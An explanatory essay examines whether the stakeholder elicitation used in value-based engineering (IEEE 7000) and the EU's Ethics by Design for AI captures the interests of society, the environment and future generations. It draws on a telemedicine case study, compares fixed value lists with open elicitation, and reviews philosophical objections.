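# Value-based engineering and ethics by design for AI: can stakeholder elicitation capture the values of society and the environment?

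## How values, stakeholders and requirements are connected

Value-based engineering and ethics by design are methods for working out which values a technical system would serve or harm, and for writing those values into the design while engineers can still change it. A value is something people hold to be good or worth protecting, such as privacy, health or a clean environment. In most of these methods, the team behind a new system finds the relevant values at least partly by asking people who will use it or be affected by it what they care about. Any such procedure is called value elicitation.

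Asking stakeholders what they value works well when the team can find them and they have a reason to speak up. A patient usually has firm views about who reads her medical record. It is much less clear who would speak, and how forcefully, for a river that cools a data centre or for people born in 2090.

### What a value is

*Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning) defines a value as what people "consider important in life", rather than as economic worth. Its examples include children, friendship, morning tea and clean air. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) later narrowed the definition by adding "a focus on ethics and morality", which makes examples such as morning tea less central.

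Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) give a rival account in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*. They follow the German philosopher Max Scheler, for whom values exist whether or not anybody holds them, much as geometric truths do. They write that a chief executive may think privacy is outdated, but this doesn't abolish its value, and customers can still appreciate it. On this view, people discover values by feeling drawn to some things and repelled by others.

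The dispute affects how to explain what went wrong when nobody at a workshop mentions the river. On the first account, the river's cleanliness is a value only if some person or group considers it important. Such people are easy to find, but they may not have been at the workshop. On Scheler's account, the value existed regardless, and the participants failed to detect it. In practice the two positions are closer than this suggests, because people perceive Scheler's values only through feeling, so someone still has to feel that the river matters.

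Values are easy to confuse with preferences, needs, norms and rights. A preference is whatever someone happens to want, and it may soon change. A need is narrower than a value; Spiekermann and Winkler point out that many users do not feel the loss of privacy or transparency as a need. A norm is a culture's idea of acceptable conduct, and it can be bad, as when politicians make total transparency a norm so that they can watch citizens. A right is a claim that the law spells out, and the law does not yet cover everything that matters in technology. Spiekermann and Winkler name beauty, human control and transparency as values that human rights do not cover. Values are the broadest of these concepts, so they cover more of what matters, but engineers cannot build "transparency" until somebody says what would count as having it.

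### From a value to a requirement

A requirement is a statement about a system that engineers can build to and that someone can later test. *Designing for Values*, a chapter from an engineering ethics textbook, uses bridge safety to show how a value leads to requirements. Engineers first restate safety as a principle, such as that the bridge should hold five times its expected load. Since there are several ways to build such a bridge, they then have to derive detailed requirements for its particular features. Engineers have done this for safety for so long that they hardly notice the steps, but for most other values someone has to work the steps out from scratch.

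In value-based engineering (VBE), a core value is one that is central to the system, and a value quality is a concrete way in which that value is fulfilled or undermined. An ethical value requirement is a technical or organisational requirement that serves the value. In *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) take privacy as the core value and informed consent as one of its qualities. The requirement is that users can consent easily, using information that they can reach instantly and a layperson can understand. Where possible, the team sets a numerical target so that testers can check whether the system meets the requirement. A value register links the value to everything the team decided about it. Some requirements don't involve software; for example, a shop whose app lets customers call an assistant has to employ enough assistants to respond.

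### From value sensitive design to ethics by design for AI

Much of this draws on an older tradition, value sensitive design (VSD), which Batya Friedman and colleagues began in the 1990s. *About VSD*, the research group's own description, states that VSD aims to account for human values in a principled and systematic way throughout the design process. Designers using VSD cycle through conceptual work (whom does the system affect, and what does the value mean?), empirical work (what do people say and do?) and technical work (which features help or hinder the value?).

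Friedman and colleagues describe an early project on browser cookies that shows why the repetition matters. The researchers first worked out what informed consent consists of, then checked five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer against their criteria. In 1999, as in 1995, a newly installed browser accepted every cookie without telling the user. The researchers then redesigned the Mozilla browser, and trials of the redesign revealed a criterion that the conceptual work had missed: requests for consent must not distract people so much that they start clicking through by rote.

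VSD spread widely, and a Google Scholar search in October 2017 found more than 3,500 works that used the phrase "value sensitive design". In their 2022 article, Spiekermann and Winkler complain that more than two hundred case studies had not produced a process that companies could follow consistently. Their answer, VBE, adds questions drawn from named ethical theories, a detailed method for turning values into system requirements, and the aim of basing a firm's whole innovation process on human values.

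VBE was developed alongside IEEE 7000, a standard from the engineers' professional association. IEEE (2021) authorised the project in June 2016 and approved the standard in June 2021. The international standards bodies then adopted the text as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), whose introduction lists artificial intelligence among the products it covers. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the working group and Winkler was a member, so the fullest descriptions of VBE come from people who helped to develop it.

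Ethics by Design for AI originated separately, in Europe. In 2019 the European Parliament declared that any AI model deployed should have ethics by design, and two EU-funded research projects developed the idea into a method. The European Commission's *Ethics by Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* presents it to researchers as a set of concrete tasks that fit any way of developing software. Unlike VBE, which starts by asking stakeholders, the method starts from a fixed list of values. The list includes the well-being of society and the environment, which guarantees that the environment is at least mentioned.

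### Who counts as a stakeholder

A stakeholder is anyone or anything that affects a system or is affected by it. Direct stakeholders use or buy the system, while indirect stakeholders rarely or never use it but are still affected by it. In Friedman and colleagues' standard example, computerised medical records, designers often considered insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses but paid too little attention to patients' privacy. The effects on indirect stakeholders can be large. As *Designing for Values* points out, few people operate a power plant, but it may well affect the health of everyone who lives nearby. A person can be both a direct and an indirect stakeholder, like an urban planner who uses a simulation of the city she lives in.

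Both traditions count far more than living people as stakeholders. Spiekermann and Winkler's 2020 list of indirect stakeholders includes future generations, animals and nature, alongside neighbourhoods and nation states. *Methods*, a teaching chapter from the University of Washington, adds salmon, killer whales, rivers and ecosystems. It classes whales that suffer from boat noise as bystanders, along with commuters who end up in a stranger's photograph. Philosophers dispute whether a river can have a stake in anything, but the definition includes it. Who represents such parties in the design process, and how well, remains an open question.

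The founding texts offer only a little guidance on this. Friedman and colleagues recommend advocates for children or elderly people who cannot represent themselves. Such an advocate is a proxy, meaning a person, organisation or tool that speaks for a party that cannot take part. They also concede that for some designs every human being is an indirect stakeholder, and they suggest, as a rule of thumb, giving priority to those whom the system affects strongly or to large groups whom it affects somewhat. The second half of the rule favours society at large, because it lets many small effects add up. However, whoever applies the rule has to judge how many slightly affected people weigh as much as a few badly affected ones.

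A proxy can also advocate too strongly. Friedman and colleagues report that the designers of a project to simulate land use and transport sympathized with the environment, but the project had committed to treating other values, such as economic development, even-handedly. The team scheduled regular design reviews to make sure that it kept to this commitment and restrained its advocacy for the environment.

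### Three kinds of diffuse interest

A diffuse interest is one that no participant has a strong personal reason to raise, either because it is shared very widely or because those who hold it cannot speak for themselves.

Society at large consists of people who each have a small stake. Spiekermann and Winkler compare how two voice assistants in 2017 answered a user who said she was sad. The American one replied that it wished it had arms to cuddle her, and the Russian one that nobody had said life was fun. Either answer matters little to one user, but it could change how a society deals with sadness if millions of people hear it, including children who grow up with the device. Few users would spend an afternoon discussing that effect, because each has so little at stake.

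Animals, rivers and forests cannot speak for themselves. When a data centre that runs a language model draws its cooling water from a river, the fish downstream suffer from the loss of water but cannot object. 4TU, the federation of Dutch technical universities, describes animals as affected by technologies "yet structurally excluded from shaping them". The VSD method "value dams" discards any design option to which even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly object. This protects a vocal minority, but it helps the fish only if a proxy objects for them.

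AI systems can also affect people who do not exist yet. A tool that advises a city on where to put roads and housing shapes the lives of residents born long after its developers have retired, and nobody can observe what those residents will want. VSD has a branch, multi-lifespan design, for problems that outlast a single human life, such as the regrowth of an old forest. Ordinary accounting, by contrast, gives distant harms little weight. In *The Karlskrona manifesto for sustainability design*, a statement by software researchers, Becker, Chitchyan, Duboc and colleagues (2014) object that planners discount the far future until it counts as worthless. The arithmetic supports their objection. A planner who discounts at a yearly rate *r* divides a loss that lies *t* years ahead by (1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>. At 5 per cent, damage of one million euros a century from now counts today as about 7,600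 euros.

A single system can affect all of these interests at once, as the carbon emissions from training a large model do. The interests are still worth distinguishing, because a remedy for one may be useless for another. With a good survey, researchers can reach a scattered public, but they can consult the residents of 2090 only through proxies, by asking people alive today what they would want for those future residents.

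### Five dimensions of sustainability

Researchers need a way to sort the values that people name in an elicitation exercise, so they can see which interests it has captured. Several studies use the five dimensions of sustainability from *The Karlskrona manifesto for sustainability design*.

| Dimension | What it covers | An example for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | A person's health, education, skills and access to services | Whether a tutoring system leaves pupils better at arithmetic |
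| Social | Communities, their solidarity and their services | What a news recommender does to trust between citizens |
| Economic | Capital and added value | Whether the service pays for itself |
| Environmental | Water, land, air, minerals and ecosystem services | How much water and electricity the data centre consumes |
| Technical | The longevity of systems and their capacity to adapt | Whether engineers can still maintain the software in ten years |

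In an ordinary project, the user represents the individual dimension, the firm represents the economic one and the engineers represent the technical one, but nobody represents the social and environmental dimensions by default. This is a conjecture, and counting values by dimension is one way to test it.

Such counts can show that participants mentioned the environment, but not whether they were thinking about future generations. The manifesto defines environmental sustainability as improving human welfare through the protection of natural resources, so under this definition a river matters for what it supplies to people. It has no separate dimension for future generations because it treats long-term effects as part of all five dimensions. VSD's founding list of thirteen values also has no separate entry for future generations, but includes them under environmental sustainability, which it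 describes in terms of ecosystems that meet present needs "without compromising future generations".

### Where a diffuse interest drops out

An interest has to get through three stages before it changes a product, and it can drop out at any of them. Success at one stage is a poor predictor of success at the next. For example, a workshop may produce a long list of environmental values that has no effect on the finished system.

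Stakeholders may never mention an environmental interest. For example, a team might invite users, buyers and perhaps one or two critics, who discuss price, privacy and convenience but not the effect on a river.

Even when a stakeholder names a diffuse interest, it may rank low. One way to pick out core values in VBE is to count how often stakeholders mention each one. Spiekermann and Winkler warn that the most frequent values can overshadow more essential ones, and they rely on an expert's judgement to correct for this. The correction matters a great deal for diffuse interests, because by definition few participants have reason to repeat them.

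A value may also rank high, but nobody can turn it into a requirement. Engineers could replace "respect the river", which is too vague to build from, with a limit on the litres of water used per thousand queries. The operator can meter this, but the limit leaves out the temperature of the water that flows back, drought upstream and other data centres on the same river. Society's interests are even harder to turn into requirements. The Karlskrona manifesto separates the effects of producing software from the effects of using it, and both from the systemic effects of wide use over many years. Tests before release can reveal some effects of production and use, but they cannot show how a voice assistant will have changed the way people in a country deal with sadness after ten years of use at home.

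## What the written methods prescribe: IEEE 7000 and Ethics by Design for AI

A written method shows what a design team could capture by following every instruction, but it is not evidence that any team has done so. If no step prompts the team to consider the environment, even a diligent team can miss it. Both IEEE 7000 and Ethics by Design for AI include steps where a team can consider society or the environment, but these steps come at different points in the work, which affects what each method is likely to capture.

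### Describing the system and listing stakeholders

*Ethics by Design and Research Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (Jansen, Henschke and colleagues, 2021) divides IEEE 7000 into five processes. The team explores the context of the system, elicits values, turns them into requirements and designs the system around the risks to those requirements. Throughout, it records its decisions and the reasons for them. VBE details how to carry out each process.

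A specialist called a Value Lead guides the work. Spiekermann and Winkler expect this person to know moral philosophy, understand common values such as privacy in technical detail, and have a good grasp of system development. The whole team, including its managers, remains responsible for ethics, and the Value Lead is not in charge of it. In practice, though, the Value Lead has a lot of influence because they interpret what stakeholders say.

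Much of the published description of VBE draws on one example, a telemedicine start-up that planned to launch in Austria. *A Telemedicine Case Study for the early phases of Value based Engineering* (Spiekermann, Winkler and Bednar, 2019) describes how the early steps were applied to the start-up, following an August 2019 draft of the standard. Patients would talk by video to a general practitioner, who could refer them to a specialist from the company's database. The company would fill the database by asking doctors around the country which colleagues they would go to themselves.

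The team starts with a concept of operations, a rough sketch of the system's parts, stakeholders and data flows. It also has to imagine the system with a large market share. For the start-up, the researchers assumed that its referrals would bring recommended specialists 30 to 40 per cent of their business. Assumptions like this help the team see some effects on society early. A referral service of that size has power over a whole profession, and a good doctor missing from the database could lose many patients.

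The sketch also includes outside suppliers. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) recommend that the analysis cover at least all direct suppliers, especially any that handle personal data. The start-up planned to store patient records with a cloud provider, so the water that cools the provider's servers strictly speaking falls within the analysis, but nothing prompts the team to ask about it. When the researchers rated how much control the start-up had over its suppliers, they looked at patient records, video chats, data on specialists and the network of doctors.

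The next step is to list the stakeholders. According to Spiekermann and Winkler, the start-up had twenty. They mention five, including students who want a sick note on exam day and young doctors who have yet to earn a reputation. The list in the case study itself has nine. The direct stakeholders are patients, the start-up's own doctors and the start-up as an organisation. The indirect ones are the recommended specialists, the specialists left out, the doctors who recommend them, an advisory board, insurance companies and society at large, but this list does not include the environment.

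Society was on the list, but Spiekermann and colleagues proposed consulting only the start-up's managers, its technical expert, patients of various ages, several kinds of doctor, medical associations and insurers. None of them speaks for society at large, unless the patients count. Students on a master's course in innovation management ended up playing the stakeholders.

The environment's absence from the list is only weak evidence, since a video clinic doesn't obviously pollute and may even save car journeys. Still, Spiekermann and Winkler count nature among the indirect stakeholders of technology. If it was missing from the list in their own demonstration, a company less interested in ethics will probably leave it out too.

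### Three questions about values

To elicit values, the team and a broad group of stakeholder representatives answer questions drawn from three ethical theories. Spiekermann and Winkler word them roughly as follows:

- **Utilitarianism**, which judges actions by their consequences: if the system were used at scale, which human, social, economic or other values would it affect, for better or worse?
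- **Virtue ethics**, which is about good character: what would use at scale do, in the long run, to the character of the people affected?
- **Duty ethics**, which is about principles that one ought to keep: which of your own principles or priorities does the system touch that matter so much that you want society to preserve them?

If the local culture has an ethical tradition that goes beyond these theories, the team adds a fourth question based on it.

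These questions cover society at large fairly well. Because participants have to imagine use at scale, they can notice effects too small for any single user to mention. The virtue question is also the natural place to ask how a voice assistant affects a country's way of dealing with sadness.

The questions cover the fish less well. Fish have no character to corrupt, and the utilitarian question includes them only under the words "other values". The 2020 version of that question covers consequences for all direct and indirect stakeholders, which would include the fish if someone had listed them as stakeholders.

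The duty question is the most promising one for an interest that no participant holds, because it isn't about what the participant stands to gain or lose. Someone who has never seen the river can still believe that nobody should drain rivers, and someone without children can believe that nobody should build a city in a way that harms people born in 2090. Whether participants use the question this way is an empirical matter. In the telemedicine case, the published list of values that the students named includes no environmental value.

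VBE also takes rules for the discussion from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Everyone should be able to take part as an equal, challenge any claim and speak freely about what they want. These rules protect a nurse from a domineering chief executive, for example. But they do nothing for anyone outside the discussion, even if the patients, doctors and insurers in it follow them perfectly.

### Sorting values and filling the gaps

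The Value Lead, whom the 2020 article calls a value expert, then sorts what people have said, which takes interpretation. In the telemedicine case, one participant worried that patients would lie on a video call to get a quick sick note, and that the service encouraged this lack of accountability. The expert inferred that honesty was at stake, in addition to the accountability the participant had named.

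The categories for sorting come from Max Scheler's value ethics. Security, for instance, is a core value, and its qualities include confidentiality, integrity and availability. VBE places value dispositions below these qualities. They are features of a system, such as encryption, that allow a value to emerge. Engineers can build security only indirectly, through such features, and whether people end up secure also depends on how they use the product.

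In Scheler's scheme anything around us can carry values, including nature, so a river can carry them even if nobody owns or uses it. The environment thus has a firmer place in the theory than in the procedure, where the Value Lead mainly sorts what somebody has said. Before settling on the core values, the Value Lead should ask the stakeholder representatives whether anything important is missing, but this is a weak safeguard for an interest that the same representatives have already overlooked.

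After that, the expert uses the law and the philosophical literature to complete each core value. Participants in the telemedicine case had described privacy as control over health data, security and anonymity. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also covers people's access to their data, their right to take it elsewhere and limits on further use. Most patients would not have thought of all these things, so the step adds substantially to what they said.

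However, it only adds detail to core values that the team has already found. Data protection law can add detail to privacy because participants mentioned privacy, but if nobody has mentioned the river, there is no core value for environmental law to add detail to.

### Seven criteria for ranking

The organisation's leaders and the stakeholder representatives now rank the core values by importance. Spiekermann and Winkler reproduce seven criteria from the standard, which amount to the following:

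1. Stakeholders agree that the system is good for society and does no unnecessary harm.
2. The organisation does not treat people merely as means.
3. Its leaders can take responsibility for the ranking according to their own principles.
4. It respects its own stated ethical principles, if it has any.
5. It can commit itself to the ranking in its business mission.
6. It preserves the environment as far as possible.
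7. It takes existing ethical guidelines into account.

The environmental criterion applies whatever the stakeholders said, so it brings in a diffuse interest even if none of them mentioned the environment. The criterion about guidelines can also bring in the interests of society and nature, because some guidelines, including the EU's guidelines on AI, cover both.

The criterion about society depends on stakeholders agreeing that the system is good for society, which makes it weaker than it looks. If the group consists of users and doctors, only they judge what is good for society. No criterion mentions future generations, although a team may consider them when it thinks about society or the environment.

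Laws and guidelines can raise the priority of a value that stakeholders rank low, as a case from a fashion shop shows. Students at the Vienna University of Economics and Business studied an app that tracks customers inside the shop, and found that elderly customers cared more about getting help than about privacy. Spiekermann and Winkler explain that the check against laws and guidelines would still rank privacy high enough for the app to comply with them. The law here overrides the stakeholders' preferences to protect the stakeholders themselves. The environmental criterion also raises the priority of values, but it does so to protect parties who are absent.

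The criterion of preserving the environment as far as possible is less clear. The more sensible reading is that leaders should compare rankings and prefer the one that would lead to less damage, since a literal reading would count against any system that uses electricity.

The telemedicine start-up can serve as a test of the environmental criterion. The researchers recommended that it put knowledge first and become a platform on which doctors help each other with difficult cases, which would mean storing and sharing patient data. The chief executive preferred to put equality first, so that anyone could find a good specialist regardless of money or insurance. Under his plan, the company would keep contact with patients brief and store as little data as possible. This would presumably take fewer servers, so the environmental criterion would count slightly in favour of his plan. The criterion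 can therefore influence a design even when no stakeholder has named an environmental value.

The people doing the ranking decide how much influence it has. The list gives no weights, so even if seven criteria can produce a consistent ranking, leaders may decide that the business mission matters more than the river.

Scheler offers a further guide by ranking some values higher than others. The signs of a higher value include that it endures, that it runs deep and that people want it for its own sake. On this basis, Spiekermann and Winkler place respect between doctors above efficiency, because it always makes sense to ask what efficiency is good for. None of these tests depends on how many people raised a value, which should help diffuse interests. But applying them requires good judgement, and two people may well disagree about how deep a value runs.

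In the telemedicine case, the chief executive ranked the values by arranging the groups into a coherent story for his business. Empathy, fairness and efficiency had only a marginal place in it. The 2020 guidance gives executives less freedom. They should not impose a ranking by "brute force" and need the true consent of the stakeholder representatives. The company must also consider dropping the product on ethical grounds, which may be the only decision that helps a river already running low.

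### From privacy to a requirement that someone can test

Once a value has a high rank, VBE is thorough about getting it into the product. For informed consent at the telemedicine start-up, Spiekermann and Winkler derive four possible requirements:

- The company gives patients a meaningful and complete description of how it will process their data.
- Patients give their consent truly voluntarily.
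- They can easily find a way to decline.
- Safeguards keep them from agreeing to something that they do not understand.

Nobody could test these yet, since a company's lawyers and its patients may disagree about what counts as meaningful. The team therefore has to make them more specific, for instance by requiring that laypeople can understand the information, and add a threshold where it can. A tester might then show the consent screen to fifty people without legal training and ask them where their health data will go. If fewer than the threshold of, say, forty-five answer correctly, the company has to rewrite the screen. Without a threshold, it could do what many European firms do and cover half the screen with a consent form until the user gives in.

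The next step is risk-based design. For each requirement, the team identifies threats, which are anything that could prevent the company from fulfilling it. The team then looks for a control against each threat. If the threat is a twelve-page privacy notice that nobody reads, the control might be a five-line summary that appears before the patient can agree. These controls are the system requirements that developers work from. Requirements that need no technology go straight to management.

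A light version of the analysis is enough for most requirements. The team uses a more demanding version where failure to meet a requirement would break the law or be likely to harm stakeholders' life or health, and it then assesses how that failure would affect each group of stakeholders. The start-up's privacy requirements need the demanding version because it would handle health data. A limit on water use would also need it if the law protected the river, or if the team regarded the fish as stakeholders whose lives were in danger. The definition of a stakeholder allows the team to include fish, but few teams would insist on it.

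The team numbers each link of this chain in the value register, so that an auditor can trace a feature of the app back to the value it serves. Under the 2020 guidance, the team also records who took part, where they disagreed and which executives signed off the ranking. The register would therefore show who was responsible if leaders put an environmental value last, but if no one had raised such a value, it would have no entry and an auditor would not notice the omission.

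### How Ethics by Design for AI works

In Ethics by Design for AI, the team starts with values that have already been chosen. Two EU-funded projects, SHERPA and SIENNA, developed the method. According to SHERPA's *Ethics by Design*, it was promoted because researchers working on AI in EU programmes lacked both ethical awareness and specific guidance, so the EU risked funding harmful systems.

Brey, Lundgren and colleagues wrote the first version for SHERPA in *Guidelines for the Ethical Development of AI and Big Data Systems*. They found more than 70 sets of guidelines and built on 25, most closely those of the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI. They arrived at seven requirements, including individual, societal and environmental well-being, and attached them to the phases of CRISP-DM, a common procedure for data analysis projects.

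When a team estimates costs and benefits at the start of a project, these guidelines say it has to include those to society at large as well as those to the business. The team also checks the business objectives against all seven requirements. If the objectives conflict with a requirement and no change can fix this, the team should end the project. The later guidance for EU researchers keeps this rule.

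SIENNA then revised the method and reduced the values to six. Brandt Dainow and Philip Brey wrote the version that the European Commission published in November 2021. Its six principles are respect for human agency; privacy and data governance; fairness; individual, social and environmental well-being; transparency; and accountability and oversight. Dainow was also a member of the IEEE 7000 working group, so the two methods did not develop entirely independently.

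The method has five layers, which run from the abstract to the specific. Jansen and colleagues illustrate some of them with fairness:

| Layer | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Values | The six principles | Fairness |
| Ethical requirements | Conditions that the system must meet | The system shows no unfair bias by race or gender |
| Guidelines | Tasks for each phase of development | Screen the data for bias while collecting it |
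| AI methodologies | The team's usual way of working | Find the matching step in CRISP-DM or Agile |
| Tools and methods | Specific aids | Datasheets for Datasets, a form that documents a dataset |

Ethics by Design for AI places the environment in its top layer, alongside fairness. Developers must pay attention to the sustainability of the system and its supply chain, which covers data centres and their water use more directly than anything in IEEE 7000. For AI inside a physical device, this includes the materials and what happens to the device at the end of its life. The lower layers offer less help with the environment. The example in the bottom layer is a tool for documenting data, so a team that wants to measure water use has to look elsewhere.

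Development has six phases: setting objectives, specifying requirements, high-level design, collecting and preparing data, detailed design and development, and testing. Several early tasks concern society or the environment. While setting objectives, the team has to reject any likely to damage the environment or social institutions. If using the system could cause significant damage to either, the team should carry out a social or environmental impact assessment. During high-level design, the team checks whether the system could physically harm people, animals, property or the environment, and adds features to reduce the danger.

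A separate requirement covers harm to society. If a system has uses in the media, politics or online communities, the team must assess whether it could damage public communication, democratic processes or social relations, for example by spreading fake news or shutting people into filter bubbles. The team must do this even if every user is happy with the product. A survey of satisfied users would be unlikely to reveal such harm.

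The method reaches researchers through Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. According to Jansen and colleagues, applicants whose projects involve AI have to answer a list of ethical questions. One is whether the system could have negative social or environmental effects, in its intended use or another plausible use. Applicants who answer yes may have to explain how they will address these effects, but they are free to use another method to do so.

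### What a fixed list guarantees and what it misses

A fixed list at least requires somebody to consider the environment before the design begins, even in the many projects where no stakeholder would have brought it up. In IEEE 7000, the environmental criterion comes only at the ranking, after the core values have been identified. A Value Lead could go back and add another value, but the published steps do not include this. If nobody does, the river may affect the ranking and still have no requirement, threshold or entry in the register.

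However, being on the list does not guarantee that a value will receive much effort. The European Commission's guidance marks its strictest requirements with a capitalised "MUST", and the environmental one is that development must "be mindful of principles of environmental sustainability". A company can meet that requirement and still damage the environment. The team should document its efforts to consider the system's environmental impact "whenever relevant", but the team itself initially judges what is relevant.

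The wording of a list also affects which interests it includes. The guidance defines environmental well-being partly as the good functioning of ecosystems, so fish matter beyond the services they provide to people. It defines social well-being in terms of flourishing societies with working institutions. Neither definition mentions future people, so their inclusion depends on the word "sustainability". IEEE 7000's ranking criteria have a similar gap, but a participant can still raise the interests of future people in answer to an open question.

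Spiekermann and Winkler object to fixed lists mainly because the lists leave out what matters in a particular case. For example, compassion and discipline are important in a voice assistant but appear on none of the widely accepted lists. Spiekermann and Winkler also argue that a list narrows what people notice, so they want Value Leads to keep such lists out of the elicitation.

Their evidence comes from the shop app. One group of students read a list that included privacy and concluded that privacy was the most important issue. Another group did not read the list but visited the shop, talked to elderly customers, and decided that helpfulness was the most important value. This is weak evidence against lists, because only the second group talked to customers, and those conversations alone could explain the result.

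Even if lists do influence people in this way, the effect may be welcome for diffuse interests. Students who had read a list that included the environment might have been more likely to mention it. Withholding the list keeps it from leading people to name privacy instead of helpfulness, but also removes one of the few things that might have reminded them of the environment.

VBE supplements stakeholders' views with outside guidelines when it ranks values, and Ethics by Design supplements its list of values with outside stakeholders' views when the team sets objectives and requirements. Ethics by Design also recommends a risk assessment for the specific project, preferably by an ethicist, which could identify a value missing from the list. But its guidance asks teams to consult stakeholders only "whenever possible and relevant", so a team in a hurry may rely on the list alone. A hurried team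 using IEEE 7000 is more likely to rely on the stakeholders who were easiest to invite. Relying on the list is safer for a river, but relying on those stakeholders may well be safer for an elderly shopper.

### Where the methods stand in 2026

Both methods still seem to be based on their 2021 texts. IEEE reviews its standards at least every ten years, so IEEE 7000 is due for review by 2031. Its use is voluntary, and a notice accompanying IEEE standards warns that they do not guarantee environmental protection, among other things. The introduction to the ISO/IEC/IEEE edition recommends the standard to organisations of any size, and adds that it is easier to apply where management is ready to involve many stakeholders and set aside enough time.

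The Commission's guidance has even less force. It carries a disclaimer that it is not official EU guidance, and Horizon Europe applicants do not have to follow it. The EU AI Act, by contrast, is binding law. Jansen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that Ethics by Design had few actual use cases. SHERPA ran two training courses on the method in October of that year, which drew 140 registrations and 70 attendees.

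A later proposal, the AI4People Institute's 2024 report *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI*, combines the two approaches. It adopts the Commission's idea of Ethics by Design and names VBE as one of its sources. The process starts with the organisation and ends with monitoring after release. Teams draw up an inventory of ethical principles and also elicit values from people, which in theory guarantees that the listed principles are considered while leaving room for values that aren't on the list. The report includes a guide to identifying everyone whom a system affects. But when it explains whose moral expectations the elicitation should respect, it names the people who design, deploy, use and maintain the system. That leaves out most of society, and the river would again be protected only by the list of principles.

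## Theoretical arguments about who can speak for society and nature

Philosophers, economists and political theorists have given reasons to think that inviting more people would do less than one might expect to close the gaps in IEEE 7000 and Ethics by Design. Participants may report only what they happen to want, and most people with a small stake will not take part. A river cannot take part, so someone has to speak for it, and it is unclear who has the right to do so.

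### From what people want to what matters

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objects that value sensitive design has no way to tell moral values from "mere preferences, wishes, and whims". Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018), in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, use her objection to argue that designers need an ethical theory as well. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Elicitation shows which values stakeholders hold.
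2. That people hold a value does not show that they should.
3. Designers need to know which values they should serve, and which should give way in a conflict.
4. So designers cannot rely on elicitation alone.

A team that goes straight from the first point to a design commits what these philosophers call the naturalistic fallacy, by treating a fact about people's opinions as if it settled what is right. Manders-Huits gives the example of an online system that advises patients with aneurysms without showing how it reaches its advice. If a survey found that many patients feared for their autonomy, the designers would know that patients were worried, but not whether the system wronged them. Some patients may misunderstand how the system works, and they may mean different things by "autonomy".

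A diffuse interest, such as the health of a river, can be important even if none of twenty stakeholders mentions it. Even if all twenty do, that doesn't show that it should take priority over a cheaper service.

Wessel Reijers and Bert Gordijn share the worry and would replace values with virtues. *Combinatory and Complementary Practices of Values and Virtues in Design* (Umbrello, 2020) describes their method, in which designers collect stories from people who make, use or govern a technology, ask which virtues its use cultivates, and then recommend changes to training and regulation as well as to the product. This expands what designers can change but does much less to expand the range of people they hear from, because the stories still come mostly from people who already have a role in the technology.

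Jacobs and Huldtgren think that very general principles, such as the utilitarian principle, are too vague to settle a design question. They also reject reasoning only from past cases, because designers need some principle to tell which cases are alike. They prefer theories in between, which offer a few principles for a particular field, and name three theories they consider suitable.

The three theories differ greatly in how directly they cover the river. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress wrote their principles for medicine, with patients and research subjects in mind. The capability approach, which *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* later built into a design method, asks what people are able to do and be, so it covers a river mainly through the people who fish or swim in it. Martin Peterson's theory includes sustainability as one of its five principles. Jacobs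 and Huldtgren let designers choose, so a team could adopt a theory that hardly mentions the environment and still meet their demand for an ethical theory.

Umbrello replies that value sensitive design already works with any moral theory a team likes. Designers have combined it with just war theory for a missile interface and with care ethics for robots that look after elderly people. He adds that its founders treat human well-being, justice and dignity as universal values. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, however, quotes the founders as having no "definitive answer" on universal values, though they had earlier been certain that some existed. Donia and Shaw (2021), in *Ethics and Values in Design*, reviewed 18 approaches and rated value sensitive design as normatively weak, because it suggests values to designers without requiring any. A team could therefore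 follow the method and still choose a moral theory that gives the river no weight.

### Perceiving a value that is not one's own

A bolder reply in defence of VBE rests on Scheler's view that people perceive values that exist independently of them. If he is right, a participant who says that the river matters is giving evidence of its value, as a witness would, and her statement need not reflect her own interests. Inferring what matters from what people say would then be ordinary reasoning from testimony rather than a fallacy.

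Spiekermann's *Value-Based Engineering* illustrates such a perception with security scanners that make passengers stand with their hands up and legs apart. People have learned to associate this posture with criminals, so they feel ashamed and uneasy. An onlooker can presumably feel this on a passenger's behalf, as the reply requires. But the example also raises a doubt, because the feeling depends on a learned association. Someone who had never seen an arrest might go through the scanner and feel nothing.

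In *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2024) conclude, contrary to Scheler, that values are social and that people keep reinterpreting them. They write that respect for persons had no connection to medicine until the 1970s, when people began to interpret it as requiring doctors to get patients' consent before experimenting on them. A follower of Scheler can answer that the doctors finally noticed something that had always been true. Both accounts fit the history, so the history doesn't show which is right.

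Disagreement between participants is a harder test of stakeholder elicitation. Suppose that at a workshop about a data centre, an angler says lowering the river would destroy something precious, and a shopkeeper says it is only water. They may disagree partly about facts, such as how many fish would survive a dry August, which a biologist can help answer. But they might agree on every fact and still disagree about what the river is worth.

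A defender of VBE can say that the angler and the shopkeeper each perceive a real value and overlook another. The angler sees the worth of a living river, and the shopkeeper sees what the data centre would do for the town. This is plausible, and it fits the claim in *How Value based Engineering is Life Engineering* that Scheler's philosophy suits VBE because it respects how values differ between contexts. On this view the team should record both values, but it still has no way to decide which to put first, or what to do if the shopkeeper considers the river carefully and still doesn't see its worth.

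If one of the two is misperceiving, the team needs a way to find out which. People can check what they see by moving closer or turning on a light. Scheler's signs of a higher value, such as depth, offer no independent check, because participants have to feel depth too. The team can't trust the majority either, since Scheler thought that resentment could distort the feelings of an entire society. It could rely on the Value Lead's sensibility, but that gives one person a lot of authority without explaining how they earned it. If it instead asks the angler and the shopkeeper for reasons, it needs the kind of theory that Jacobs and Huldtgren called for.

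So the reply is a stronger argument for listing a value than for ranking it. One witness can be right about something nineteen others missed, which gives the team a reason to record the angler's value even if nobody repeats it. *The moral psychology of value sensitive design* (Umbrello, 2018) similarly concludes that moral intuitions in general are insufficient for judging new technologies but still very useful for informing the people who develop them. This limit probably matters most for effects that nobody has experienced yet, since participants have nothing to react to.

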